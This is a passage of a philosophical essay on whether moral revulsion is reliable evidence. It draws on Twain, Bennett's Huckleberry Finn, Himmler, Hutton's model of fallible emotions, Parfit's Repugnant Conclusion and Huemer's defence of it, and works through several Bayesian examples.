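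The Colorado campaigners also apparently thought they had to strengthen voters' disgust with false statements of fact. When disgust depends on statements of fact, people can test it by checking whether those statements are true.

### Horror at slavery and cruelty

In December 1939 the German businessman Oskar Schindler saw the SS raid the Jewish quarter of Kraków. According to Thomas Keneally's book about him, quoted in Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, the sight aroused "a fundamental disgust" in him, which later drove him to risk his life to save Jews. His case counts against any simple rule that anger is trustworthy and disgust is not.

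Holton also reports a memory of Mark Twain's. Twain grew up in Missouri, where slavery was legal. As a schoolboy he had no aversion to it, because the newspapers never criticised it and the clergy taught that God approved of it. When he was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly. The slave died within an hour. Twain believed the man had a right to kill his slave, but the killing seemed to him pitiful "and somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why.

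The boy was right about the killing, but he felt nothing about slavery itself, and neither did most of the white adults around him. Revulsion can also fail by not occurring when a doctrine is false. A full record would have to include such failures along with the false alarms.

| | People recoiled | People stayed calm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine now thought false | "A man may kill his slave for clumsiness" (Twain, aged ten) | "People may own slaves" (most white people in Twain's town) |
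| Doctrine now thought true | "Black and white people may marry" (many Americans in 1958) | "Parents should feed their children" (almost everyone) |

Adding examples to each box won't produce the rates that a Bayes factor requires, because people remember the dramatic cases, much as they remember Galileo and forget the cranks. We also have no reason to expect the same rate for every subject. A person's revulsion may be reliable about physical cruelty and unreliable about anything concerning sex or race.

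### Scoring the record without assuming the answers

The table relies on what people think now. A segregationist in 1958 would have put interracial marriage in the top row. If he had seen Gallup's later figures, he could have said they showed that the nation's conscience had dulled.

Cullity's *As You Were?* explains why it is hard to know how far to trust moral impressions by comparing them with hunches about people. If Betty seems friendly when you meet her, you will eventually find out whether she is, and after enough meetings you will know how far to trust your hunches. But if an act seems wrong, no later event settles whether it was. Cullity replies that you can often work out afterwards what was wrong with it. An act that merely seemed shabby may turn out to have been exploitative, callous or disloyal. You can also compare your reaction with other people's. If you have usually found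 a reason in the past, you have some grounds for trusting your unease even when you can't find one.

But people are good at inventing reasons to suit their feelings. Cullity answers that nobody could show that all judgements about moral reasons are mere rationalisations, because anyone who tried would have to recognise good moral reasons and find that people's judgements seldom match them. This refutes total scepticism, but it doesn't help with the segregationist, who also had reasons. He might have said that mixed marriages were hard on the children, and felt that this vindicated his unease.

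A feeling that nearly a whole country shares can be mistaken. Almost no Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1958 and almost all did in 2021, so either nearly everyone was wrong then or nearly everyone is wrong now. Gallup also found large differences between groups in the same year. In 1968, 17% of white adults approved, against 56% of other adults. In 1991, approval was 33% in the South and 60% in the West, and 27% among people aged 50 or over and 64% among those under 30. When groups disagree this much, the reactions of a great many people in at least one of them must be misleading.

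Disagreement doesn't show which group is mistaken, and people disagreed about slavery too. But it does give each side a reason to ask what its reaction depends on. Sometimes a person can see by her own standards that the cause is irrelevant. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, mentions hangovers, irritating noises and bad moods, which nobody thinks affect whether a remark was wrong. These influences may be small, as the effect of bad smells in the laboratory turned out to be. Upbringing has a much larger influence. Twain's town lay across the river from Illinois, where slavery was largely illegal. A white Missourian who realised he would probably have felt differently had he been born a mile to the east had good reason to re-examine his feelings. So did his counterpart in Illinois, since an upbringing can teach people to notice a wrong as well as to overlook one.

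A better test, therefore, is whether a reaction fades or grows as people learn more. In 1991, no more than 64% of any age group approved of interracial marriage. By 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved, and they had all been at least 20 in 1991. Many of them must have changed their minds, so the deaths of older people who disapproved can't explain the whole rise. If disapproval tends to fade as people get to know interracial couples, while horror at slavery tends to grow as people learn what slaves suffered, that is a reason to trust the horror more than the disapproval.

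The test has a weakness, because feelings can also fade through habit, as a reader of Caplan's post said of soldiers in wartime. Self-regard can have the same effect. Holton cites the psychologist Roy Baumeister's finding that people who take part in atrocities often come to believe the atrocities are right. They have seen more of the killing than anyone else, but they also have a strong motive to think well of themselves.

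### Bennett's three consciences

People sometimes recoil from a doctrine they still believe, and blame themselves for recoiling. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) discusses three men who held what he calls a bad morality, meaning one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He asks how each man's morality affected his sympathy, which for Bennett covers all fellow-feeling, including horrified compassion at someone's pain. He doesn't think sympathy should always win. For example, it may be wrong for a mother to send the doctor away because her sick child screams and clings to her.

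In Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), the narrator, Huck, a boy of about thirteen, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach a place where Jim will be free, Jim talks of buying his wife and children out of slavery, and of stealing the children if he can't buy them. Huck is appalled that Jim would rob a man who has done Huck no harm. He also feels guilty for treating Miss Watson so badly. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". Then Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Soon afterwards he meets two slave-catchers, who want to know if his companion is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft believing he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

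Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of his conscience. Huck has only a feeling on the other side, and he can give no argument for it. Since he can't live up to his principles, he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest, without ever considering that the principles might be false.

In a speech to SS generals, Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and its concentration camps, spoke of what it meant to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together, and praised his men for enduring this and remaining decent. He later described a narrow path between becoming heartless and becoming soft and suffering nervous breakdowns, and boasted that the SS had kept to it. When his doctor protested at the suffering that destroying the Jews would cause, Himmler agreed that there would be much suffering and said it would be a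 great burden for him to bear. Bennett concludes that Himmler kept his sympathies but overrode them, and that doing so caused his nausea and stomach convulsions.

Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, taught that God condemns some people to eternal torment. He argued that because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. He added that the saints in heaven will rejoice as they watch the damned suffer. They will feel no pity, because they will know that it is not fitting to love those God does not love. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's. He suspects that Edwards had little sympathy to overcome, though Edwards recalled that the doctrine had once seemed horrible to him.

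Huck's sickness and the distress of Himmler's men were sound responses to false doctrines, but they had learned from those doctrines to see such feelings as weakness. An SS man who felt sick beside a mass grave might have reasoned that killing, like surgery, sickens people whether or not it is justified. On that reasoning, his nausea would be equally likely whether the doctrine was true or false, so he could ignore it.

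This reasoning is correct but incomplete, and the mother with the sick child reasons the same way. The suffering that distresses her is a real objection to holding the child down, but she can answer it because the treatment will do him good and she will be able to see whether he recovers. The SS man's only answer to the suffering in front of him was Himmler's assertion that Germany had to cleanse its soil. To override horror at an act, a person needs a justification as weighty as whatever makes the act horrible, and calling the horror soft doesn't provide one.

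Bennett recommends that people test their principles against their sympathies. His example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In one poem, Owen describes a man choking to death on gas and says that anyone who had seen it would stop telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett will not give sympathy "a blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War and not to let its many horrors turn one into a pacifist.

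Bennett also sees why this advice is easier to apply to Huck than to oneself. Nobody can coherently say that the moral principles she accepts are bad, just as she can't coherently say of a particular belief she holds that it is false. But she can be sure that some of her beliefs are false without knowing which, so she should keep her principles open to valid pressures. Bennett doesn't say how to recognise a valid pressure.

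### Did Bennett read Huck correctly?

Holton thinks Bennett is wrong about both Huck and Himmler. When Twain read the raft episode aloud on a lecture tour in 1895, he planned to introduce it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". He also added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On Holton's reading, Huck is torn between two things that both seem moral to him, rather than convinced that he should report Jim. Holton also thinks Huck's conscience is a poor guide because it troubles him whatever he does. In another passage written for the tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and is about to do the same because he hasn't.

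Twain wrote these additions more than ten years after the novel, in which Huck says he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that Huck may only mean wrong by the standards of his conscience, but Bennett's is the plainer reading of the published book. The dispute matters less for the value of Huck's feeling as evidence, because whether or not he recognised the feeling as moral, it was a response to Jim's friendship and trust, which really were reasons not to betray him.

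Holton has the better case on Himmler. In the same speech, Himmler said that SS men must be decent to people of their own blood and to nobody else, and called it a crime to worry about the rest. He was already discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, and blamed them on the strain of constantly controlling himself. There is no evidence that he ever pitied his victims. Some of his men probably did, since he worried about them having nervous breakdowns.

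A more serious objection, from Clarke's *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), is that slavery had shaped Huck's sympathies as well as his principles. In the chapter Bennett relies on, Huck feels for the stranger who owns Jim's children but not for the children. Near the end of the book, Huck could easily free Jim, who is a prisoner on a farm, but instead goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants an escape like those in adventure stories. The boys fill Jim's cabin with rats and spiders and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well this works.

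Many critics, including Clarke, read those last chapters as an allegory of how white Americans treated black people after the Civil War. If they are right, the chapters are weaker evidence about how a boy like Huck would feel, and Holton leaves them aside. But Huck's pity for the slave-owner is enough to show that his sympathy can support his bad principles.

Clarke also notes that Huck explains Jim's goodness by deciding that he is "white inside", which lets Huck help him without doubting that other black people may rightly be enslaved. Huck's sickness on the river was evidence against the claim that he ought to hand Jim over. To turn it into evidence against slavery, he would have had to ask whether Jim differed from other slaves in any way that mattered. Clarke thinks Huck could have asked this, since he knew that slavery was illegal across the river and that abolitionists thought it wrong,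 but he had given up thinking about such things.

### Hutton's model of fallible feelings

Hutton offers an answer to the question Bennett leaves open. He accepts that people's moral emotions are often unfitting, but argues that a person can still form reliable beliefs from them if she withholds judgement when she notices signs that an emotion is unfitting. He compares her to a woman whose eyes are excellent by day and useless at night. If half of what the woman sees is at night and she believes all of it, 74.5% of her beliefs are true, compared with 99% if she believes only what she sees by day.

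Hutton imagines a woman called Amina who has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting and 200 are not. If she believed whatever each one suggested, she would be right 80% of the time. But 200 of the 1,000 come with a negative feeling about the emotion itself, such as embarrassment at having become indignant. Of these, 160 are unfitting and 40 are fitting. If she set them all aside, she would be left with 760 fitting emotions and 40 unfitting ones, so 95% of her beliefs would be true.

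She also feels doubt or hesitation alongside another 40 emotions that did not embarrass her, 32 of them unfitting and 8 fitting. When she sets those aside as well, 752 fitting and 8 unfitting emotions remain, and 98.9% of her beliefs are true. But she then forms no opinion in 240 cases, including 48 in which her emotion was fitting.

Hutton says that Amina's embarrassment is no more reliable than her other emotions, because each is right four times out of five. His assumption is stronger than this makes it sound. Only a fifth of her emotions are unfitting, so embarrassment that occurred at random would be right only a fifth of the time. In his model it accompanies 80% of the unfitting emotions and 5% of the fitting ones. If it accompanied 40% of the unfitting emotions and 20% of the fitting ones, it would still be informative, but setting aside the emotions that embarrassed her would raise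 the share that are fitting only from 80% to 84%.

The jump to 98.9% also requires her doubts to catch four-fifths of the errors that her embarrassment missed. Her upbringing shaped both feelings, so if a prejudice doesn't embarrass her, she probably doesn't doubt it either. If her doubts caught only 8 of those 40 errors, she would rise from 95% to about 96%.

Huck is a harder test of Hutton's advice to heed embarrassment. He was ashamed of his compassion for Jim, which was fitting, but had no doubts about his indignation at Jim's plan to steal his own children, which was unfitting. If he followed the advice, he would set aside the compassion and keep the indignation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of his 1,000 emotions about slaves and their owners are fitting and 700 are not, and that he is ashamed of 180 of the fitting ones and 70 of the unfitting ones. If he set aside the emotions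 he was ashamed of, only 16% of those left would be fitting, down from 30% of the full set.

Someone who grew up in a prejudiced society may feel no shame or doubt about his reactions. Hutton mentions a person from a homophobic society who feels indignant when two men kiss in public. If he doesn't suspect his indignation, he won't filter it out, and he will be as unreliable as before. In the table, the rows about Amina come from Hutton's model, and the other figures are invented.

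| Person | Fitting emotions believed | Unfitting emotions believed | Beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, believing every emotion | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Amina, heeding embarrassment | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Amina, heeding embarrassment and doubt | 752 | 8 | 98.9% |
| Someone with prejudices and no doubts | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Huck, heeding his shame | 120 | 630 | 16% |

Hutton allows for such people. He says that people can't gain moral knowledge in this way if their emotions are severely out of line with moral truth or their errors come with too few warning signs, and that a thoroughly bad ideology can have the same effect. This is a fair limit on his theory, but it is hard to apply to oneself, because bad training without doubts feels the same from the inside as good training.

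Other people may notice what she can't. Hutton calculates that if she and a friend each have an independent 95% chance of noticing that an unfitting emotion is suspect, the chance that at least one of them will is 99.75%. But the judgments of friends who grew up on the same street are far from independent. In 1958 a white American who asked his white neighbours about interracial marriage would mostly have heard his own opinion repeated. The slaves in Twain's town could have told him the most about slavery, but they also had the most to lose by speaking. He remarked that if they had an aversion to slavery, they were wise and said nothing.

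### Signs that justify more or less trust

*Reasons reflection and repugnance* (2016), a chapter written against Kass, argues that wise people let an intuition replace reflection only if they have developed it through reflection, training and experience, and remain willing to question it. Repugnance may be a reason for caution, but not for ending the discussion. An experienced nurse may be right to act on her feeling that a patient is in danger before she can explain it, because for years she has found out afterwards which patients were in danger. Moral training seldom gives such clear answers. The nearest equivalent is a record of how often a person has later found a good reason for her revulsion on the subject in question.

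Someone revolted by a doctrine can guard against rationalisation by testing her reason for rejecting it on a case that doesn't revolt her. A man who objects to interracial marriage because other people will be unkind to the children should object equally to marriages between members of two unpopular churches. If he doesn't, his objection rests on something else. A woman who objects to punishing deserters' parents because they are innocent will probably find that she objects to punishing any innocent person, including one she dislikes.

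Revulsion also deserves more trust when it is a response to what people would suffer if others acted on the doctrine, and would be as strong whoever the victims were. It deserves less when it depends on who the people are, on their bodies, or on unchecked stories about them. It is better evidence when the person who feels it has met the people concerned and heard from those the doctrine would harm than when that person has only imagined them.

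A person's lack of doubt about a doctrine is a good sign for it only if she could have doubted it safely. If her teachers called every qualm a weakness or a sin, or if people who voiced qualms lost their friends, she would probably feel sure of the doctrine whether or not it was true. Shame can be taught in the same way, so before she sets a feeling aside because it embarrasses her, she should ask who taught her to be embarrassed by it and whether they had something to gain.

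Ruth's horror at executions passes some of these tests. She can name what horrifies her, the killing of a helpless person, and she would feel the same horror if she despised the prisoner. But all her friends agree with her, and she has never spoken to anyone whose relative was murdered. Talking with Martin would teach her more about her horror than talking with her friends.

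## When a good argument leads to a revolting conclusion

Martin might also offer Ruth an argument. If it is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, so she cannot accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, however much it horrifies her. She can accept the conclusion despite her horror, which philosophers call biting the bullet, or she can keep believing it is false and infer that at least one premise is false too. The second response is called a Moorean reply, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands, saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluding that the external world exists.

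McPherson (2009) points out in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that a Moorean reply, unlike an ordinary rebuttal, rejects an argument without identifying the mistake in it. Such a reply can still be reasonable. Most people cannot say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they know that things move.

### Premises and probabilities

Moore replied to a sceptical argument that rested on four assumptions. He said he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than that any one of the assumptions was true, "let alone all four". If four premises are each 90% likely and independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

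The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely as the premises all being true, and may be likelier because it could be true for another reason. So someone who is 90% sure of each of four independent premises should be at least about 66% sure of the conclusion. If she is instead 95% sure that the conclusion is false, she can be at most 5% sure that the premises are all true. She need not think any single premise very improbable, since four independent premises at 47% each have a joint probability of about 5%.

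She can't consistently keep both 66% for the premises and 5% for the conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which to change. If she judged the premises before she knew where they led, one simple method is to start with both figures and rule out the combination that the argument shows to be impossible, in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. This multiplies her odds on the conclusion by a Bayes factor of 1 divided by the probability that at least one premise is false. Here that is 1 divided by 0.34, or about 2.9, which raises the conclusion from 5% to 13%. The probability that all the premises are true falls from 66% to about 9%, but each one is still about 73% likely, because she doesn't know which ones are false.

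| Confidence in all the premises together | Bayes factor for the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 66% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 99% | 100 | 84% |

A Moorean reply is therefore reasonable against an argument with several merely probable premises, even if none of them looks wrong. It becomes harder to defend as the premises approach certainty. Ruth also needs good grounds for her 95% confidence that the doctrine is false. With the invented figures for her reactions, revulsion lowers her confidence in a doctrine only from 50% to 33%. For revulsion alone to lower it from 50% to 5%, false doctrines would have to revolt her 19 times as often as true ones.

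### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers have argued about this choice at length in connection with a claim that Derek Parfit published in 1984 and named the Repugnant Conclusion. The claim is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have very good lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Parfit later described such lives as mostly "muzak and potatoes". Few people react to the claim with horror as strong as Ruth's, but many philosophers think it is plainly false.

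Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) derives the Repugnant Conclusion from three premises. He measures well-being on a numerical scale, where a life above 0 is worth living and at 0 it makes no difference to a person whether she goes on living. He compares three worlds only by the well-being in them, leaving aside other values such as justice and knowledge.

| World | People and their well-being | Total well-being | Average |
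|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A gains a point, and the new people have lives worth living. Huemer calls the premise here the Benign Addition Principle: a world improves if everyone in it becomes better off and people with worthwhile lives join them.
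2. Z is better than A+. The two worlds contain the same people, and Z has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution. Huemer's premise is that these three things together make a world better. He calls it Non-anti-egalitarianism, because only someone who thought equality bad in itself would seem to have a reason to deny it.
3. Z is therefore better than A. This step needs transitivity, the premise that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

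The same steps can reach a level lower than 3, if a life at 3 does not sound barely worth living. They lead from ten billion people at 100 to a world with ten billion people at 101 and 2.1 trillion at 0.5, and then to 2.11 trillion people at 1.

Each premise has support besides its initial appeal. Everyone in A+ has reason to be glad that it exists instead of A, since the original million gain a point and the others would rather live at 1 than not at all. Even someone who thinks that merely possible people don't count must prefer A+, because the original million gain. Anyone who denies transitivity risks becoming what economists call a money pump. If a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can charge him a small fee each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, leaving him with what he started with, minus the fees.

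Someone who began 95% sure of each premise independently, and 95% sure that the conclusion was false, would end up about 27% confident in the conclusion on the simple method. She would need to begin a little over 98% sure of each premise to end up thinking the conclusion more likely than not. So whether to accept the conclusion depends on small differences in how sure people are of claims that almost everyone finds plausible.

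### The cost of rejecting a premise

Parfit treated the argument as a paradox and tried to say where it went wrong. In 1986 he suggested a view he called perfectionism, on which a change is for the worse if it involves losing one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. The move from A+ to Z could then be a loss because Z has no Mozart. Huemer objects that perfectionism might make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medicine, and notes that Parfit himself sometimes found the view crazy. Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to the pop singer Enya. It is hard to see why no amount of other good things could make up for the first small step down.

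Other philosophers have given up one of the other premises. The table follows Huemer's account of what each theory implies.

| Theory | Premise it rejects | Unwelcome consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Only average well-being matters | Benign Addition | Adding one unhappy person can be better than adding many slightly happy ones |
| Only lives above a certain level improve the world | Benign Addition | Enough lives barely worth living are worse than a million lives of torment |
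| Each extra life counts for less as the population grows | Benign Addition | How much reason there is to have children depends on how many ancient Egyptians there were |
| Nothing makes up for losing the best things in life | Non-anti-egalitarianism | Mozart for a few may matter more than food for millions |
| A world is better only if it is better for someone | Transitivity | Creating ten billion people in agony is an improvement if it slightly benefits those already alive |
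| "Better than" is not transitive | Transitivity | A person can pay for a series of improvements and end up where he began |

To check the second row, suppose a life improves the world only if its welfare is above 10, and a life below 10 makes the world worse by the difference. A life at 3 then counts as −7, and a life of torment at −100 counts as −110. Sixteen million people at 3, whose lives are worth living, would total −112 million, which is worse than the −110 million for a million people in torment.

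Huemer adds that no theory can avoid all such trouble, because any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises or the thought behind them. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also report proofs that avoiding the conclusion means rejecting at least one highly plausible principle. Gustaf Arrhenius writes in *One more axiological impossibility theorem* that such results seem to show that people's considered beliefs about populations are inconsistent.

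If so, everyone has to give up something that seems true. But most of the consequences in the table are unwelcome only because they clash with intuitions about cases. If someone defends the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that people cannot trust their intuitions about imaginary populations, they have to discount these intuitions too, and the rival theories then look less bad.

### The case for accepting it

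Huemer suggests four reasons why Z would seem worse than A even if it were better. People tend to compare the two worlds by asking which they would rather live in, which leaves out the 99 million extra people. They cannot picture the difference between a million people and a billion. They underestimate what small amounts add up to. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, if folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. And they may mistake a life at 2 for one at −1, because it is hard to imagine a life that is only just good.

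Dividing both populations by a million tests whether large numbers make Z seem worse than A. A then contains one person at 100, and Z contains a hundred people at 3. If Z still seems worse to someone who can easily picture a hundred people, she needs another explanation.

Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, changes what the worlds contain. A holds ten billion contented blue whales who feed on krill for eighty years, each with a lifetime total of 1,000 units of happiness. Z holds an enormous number of ordinary people who are asleep for a third of their lives, anxious or grieving for another third and happy for the rest, each with a total of 1 unit. Tännsjö doubts that Z still seems repugnant, and concludes that the original reaction was to something other than the numbers. Parfit partly agreed, writing that if the best things in life survived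 in Z, thinly spread, it would be "less repugnant", though still hard, to believe that Z was better.

This shows that people disliked the conclusion partly because it involved losing Mozart. That does not save the conclusion, which is about every very happy population. As Tännsjö grants, it would be false if there were even one happy population that no number of drab lives could improve on, and that population need not be the whales. He also admits that someone who loses the intuition that A is better does not gain an intuition that Z is, so she has to rely on the argument.

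Huemer has three further arguments, which he thinks would succeed even if the one from A+ failed. In one, a couple, Jon and Mary, are deciding whether to have a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend who advises against it sounds sensible. If the friend comes to dinner twenty years later and says it would have been better if their daughter Sally had never been born, he sounds offensive, even though everything has turned out as he expected. Huemer thinks the later reaction is the correct one, and that people underrate Sally's interests beforehand because she is not yet there to sympathise with. His simplest argument is that worthwhile lives are good, and that more of a good thing is better. A hundred dollars means less to a millionaire because it adds less to his well-being, but well-being cannot lose value in the same way, because it cannot add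 less and less to itself.

The four arguments are not fully independent, since all of them fail if adding a life that is only just worth living makes the world worse. Having four therefore adds less support than it would if they were independent. Someone who doubts the Benign Addition Principle for that reason can reply to all four, but she also has to accept the consequence about the sixteen million.

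Most people who work on the subject do not have to choose between Huemer's answer and Parfit's. Twenty-nine authors, mainly philosophers and economists, published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the search for ways to avoid it had received too much attention. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it would be desirable. Some think the intuition against it is unreliable. Others think that the idea of a life barely worth living is not well defined, or that the vast population could never exist, so the conclusion would never affect a real decision.

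The statement in effect recommends weighing repugnance with everything else instead of treating it as a veto. The number of authors is not much evidence by itself, since several, including Tännsjö, had already defended the conclusion. Parfit's change of mind about the method is more telling. Late in his career he called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because people cannot justifiably reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". On the arithmetic above, an implausible conclusion is still a reason to doubt the premises, but the premises are also a reason to doubt that the conclusion is false. Parfit had earlier counted only the first reason.

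### Trusting cases or trusting principles

The dispute about populations is part of a wider one about whether to put more trust in intuitions about particular cases or in intuitions about general principles. Peter Singer is the best-known defender of principles. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid muddying one's clothes, but not seriously wrong to spend money on luxuries that could have saved a starving child abroad. Singer thinks the cases differ in how near the child is, and that distance is morally irrelevant, so people should give up their judgement about luxuries.

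Acting on the conclusion would be expensive, which gives people a motive to find it absurd. But Singer also relies on a judgement about a case, the child in the pond. Without it, the principle that distance is irrelevant would not show that anyone has to help the nearby child or the distant one. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, observes that a sceptic could cite the same clash as a reason to trust none of these intuitions.

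Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, tried to use neuroscience to settle whether to trust the argument or the revulsion. Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. He argued that this feature triggers the emotion but makes no moral difference, so people should give less weight to the reaction against pushing and more to the principle of saving the greater number.

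The philosopher Selim Berker objected that the scans add nothing substantial to this argument. At most they show that people respond to physical closeness. To conclude that the response is a mistake, Greene also needs the claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, and his evidence for that is an intuition. Kumar and May made the same point about jurors and race. Berker's objection leaves open whether Greene is right about the bridge, but it shows that his case for principles rests on one more moral intuition, which someone horrified by the pushing may find less certain than the horror.

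Huemer gives a more careful defence of principles. People have stronger feelings about concrete cases, and evolution and culture are more likely to have shaped their views of incest or polygamy than their views of very abstract claims, such as transitivity. But general principles have a weakness too, because people judge them by the typical examples that come to mind. It sounds true that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This principle loses its appeal once we consider two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and kills him, but Righty's would have killed him if Lefty had not fired.

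Huemer therefore puts most trust in what he calls formal intuitions, such as transitivity, which restrict moral theories without calling anything good or bad. When someone proposes a counterexample to one of these, people call the case a paradox instead of dropping the principle as they do with Lefty and Righty. This is a useful test, and transitivity passes it. The other two premises of the argument about populations are less secure because they say what makes a world better, so Huemer's reason for trusting formal intuitions does not extend to them.

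Infanticide is a harder case for people who favour principles. Singer defended it in some circumstances, and answered the horror this provoked by pointing out that evolution makes people protective of babies, that babies look small and helpless, and that Plato, Aristotle and Seneca approved of killing deformed infants. Huemer thinks this is a model of how to treat a suspect intuition. He contrasts "Killing deformed human infants is acceptable" with a principle that other defenders of infanticide have used, that a being has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring it. The principle arouses no emotion, but it may seem plausible only because readers think of adults when it is put that way. Babies may be a counterexample to it, as Righty is to the principle about causes. The horror might be the product of bias, or it might be what brings the counterexample to mind, and the principle's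 lack of emotional force does not help to decide which.

*The Method of Moral Hypothesis* (Makin 2012) goes to the opposite extreme, arguing that people are right to reject any summarising principle that conflicts with a verdict they strongly held before theorising. Makin thinks it is a mistake to treat such verdicts as evidence. Paw-prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they don't explain why it is there. If hurting Jones's feelings is the reason it would be wrong to tell her a story, there is nothing further for an intuition to detect.

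Makin is right that reasons of this kind matter most once a person has them. But his rule would also have protected a segregationist in 1958 who strongly believed, before anyone argued with him, that mixed marriages were wrong.

### When confidence is not enough

McPherson asks what makes Moore's own replies so convincing, and his answer applies to revulsion too. Being very sure is not enough, because a believer in astrology may be so sure that no evidence would move him. McPherson proposes five signs that a claim deserves to defeat an argument against it:

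- people are more confident of it than of the opposing view
- few people outside philosophy accept the opposing view
- giving it up would mean revising a great many beliefs of different kinds
- it fits better with trusted ways of finding things out, such as science
- nobody has a credible explanation of how people could have come to believe it falsely

"I have hands" does well on the first four tests, and no better or worse than the sceptic's premises on the last. "This brick is solid, with no empty space in it" would once have done well on the first two. It fails as a reply to atomic physics because giving it up changes only a few beliefs, physics has better methods, and it is easy to see how people came to confuse being solid with having no visible holes.

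McPherson applies the test to "torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong", used as a reply to philosophers who say that nothing is wrong. Even this claim does worse on the test than "I have hands". Giving up all moral beliefs would leave physics and everyday perception untouched, and people have proposed many credible explanations of moral beliefs that don't depend on their being true, from self-interest to the influence of the powerful. He concludes that Moorean replies are much less promising in ethics, though they may still defeat weak arguments.

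His conclusion has less force in disputes like the one over Parfit's claim. Philosophers who say that nothing is wrong can argue for it without a moral premise, but Huemer's argument needs two. If moral beliefs in general are open to debunking, so is the belief that Z is better than A+. McPherson's signs are still useful for comparing one moral belief with another. The belief that A is better than Z does poorly by these signs, because Huemer offers explanations of why people hold it and giving it up would hardly affect anyone's other beliefs. The belief that it is wrong to torture children does far better, since someone who gave it up would have to rethink cruelty, punishment, parenthood and nearly everything else she thinks about how to treat people.

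### Intuitions as noisy data

The philosopher Nick Beckstead has a different way of deciding how much a revolting case should count against a theory. Sevilla (2019), in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, compares it to fitting a curve to measurements. A scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every point. If her instruments are accurate, she should take seriously a point far from a simple line. If they are poor, she should expect a few stray points even if the line is right, and give more weight to her reasons for preferring a simple line. Beckstead thinks moral intuitions are like readings from a poor instrument, so a revolting case is weaker evidence against a theory than it would be if our intuitions were accurate.

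In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead gives three kinds of evidence that our moral judgements are unreliable: societies have accepted practices that now seem morally absurd, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors and mental short cuts influence judgement, and philosophers have found deep inconsistencies in common moral convictions. He concludes that we should not expect any theory to fit all our most confident judgements, and that work in population ethics is largely "damage control".

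Suppose someone thinks a simple theory is 80% likely to be true and a complicated rival 20% likely. She then considers a case where her intuition agrees with the complicated theory and conflicts with the simple one.

| How often such intuitions are right | Simple theory after one conflict | Simple theory after three independent conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
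| 60% | 73% | 54% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

If intuitions are right only 60% of the time, abandoning a theory over one counterexample is an overreaction. Several counterexamples are stronger evidence together, provided the intuitions behind them do not share a source. Huemer makes a similar point about agreement. If six witnesses to a robbery who have not conferred give five different number plates, and two of them agree, that plate is probably correct, even though most of the witnesses are wrong. Agreement between two intuitions from the same upbringing is weaker evidence, more like agreement between witnesses who have conferred.

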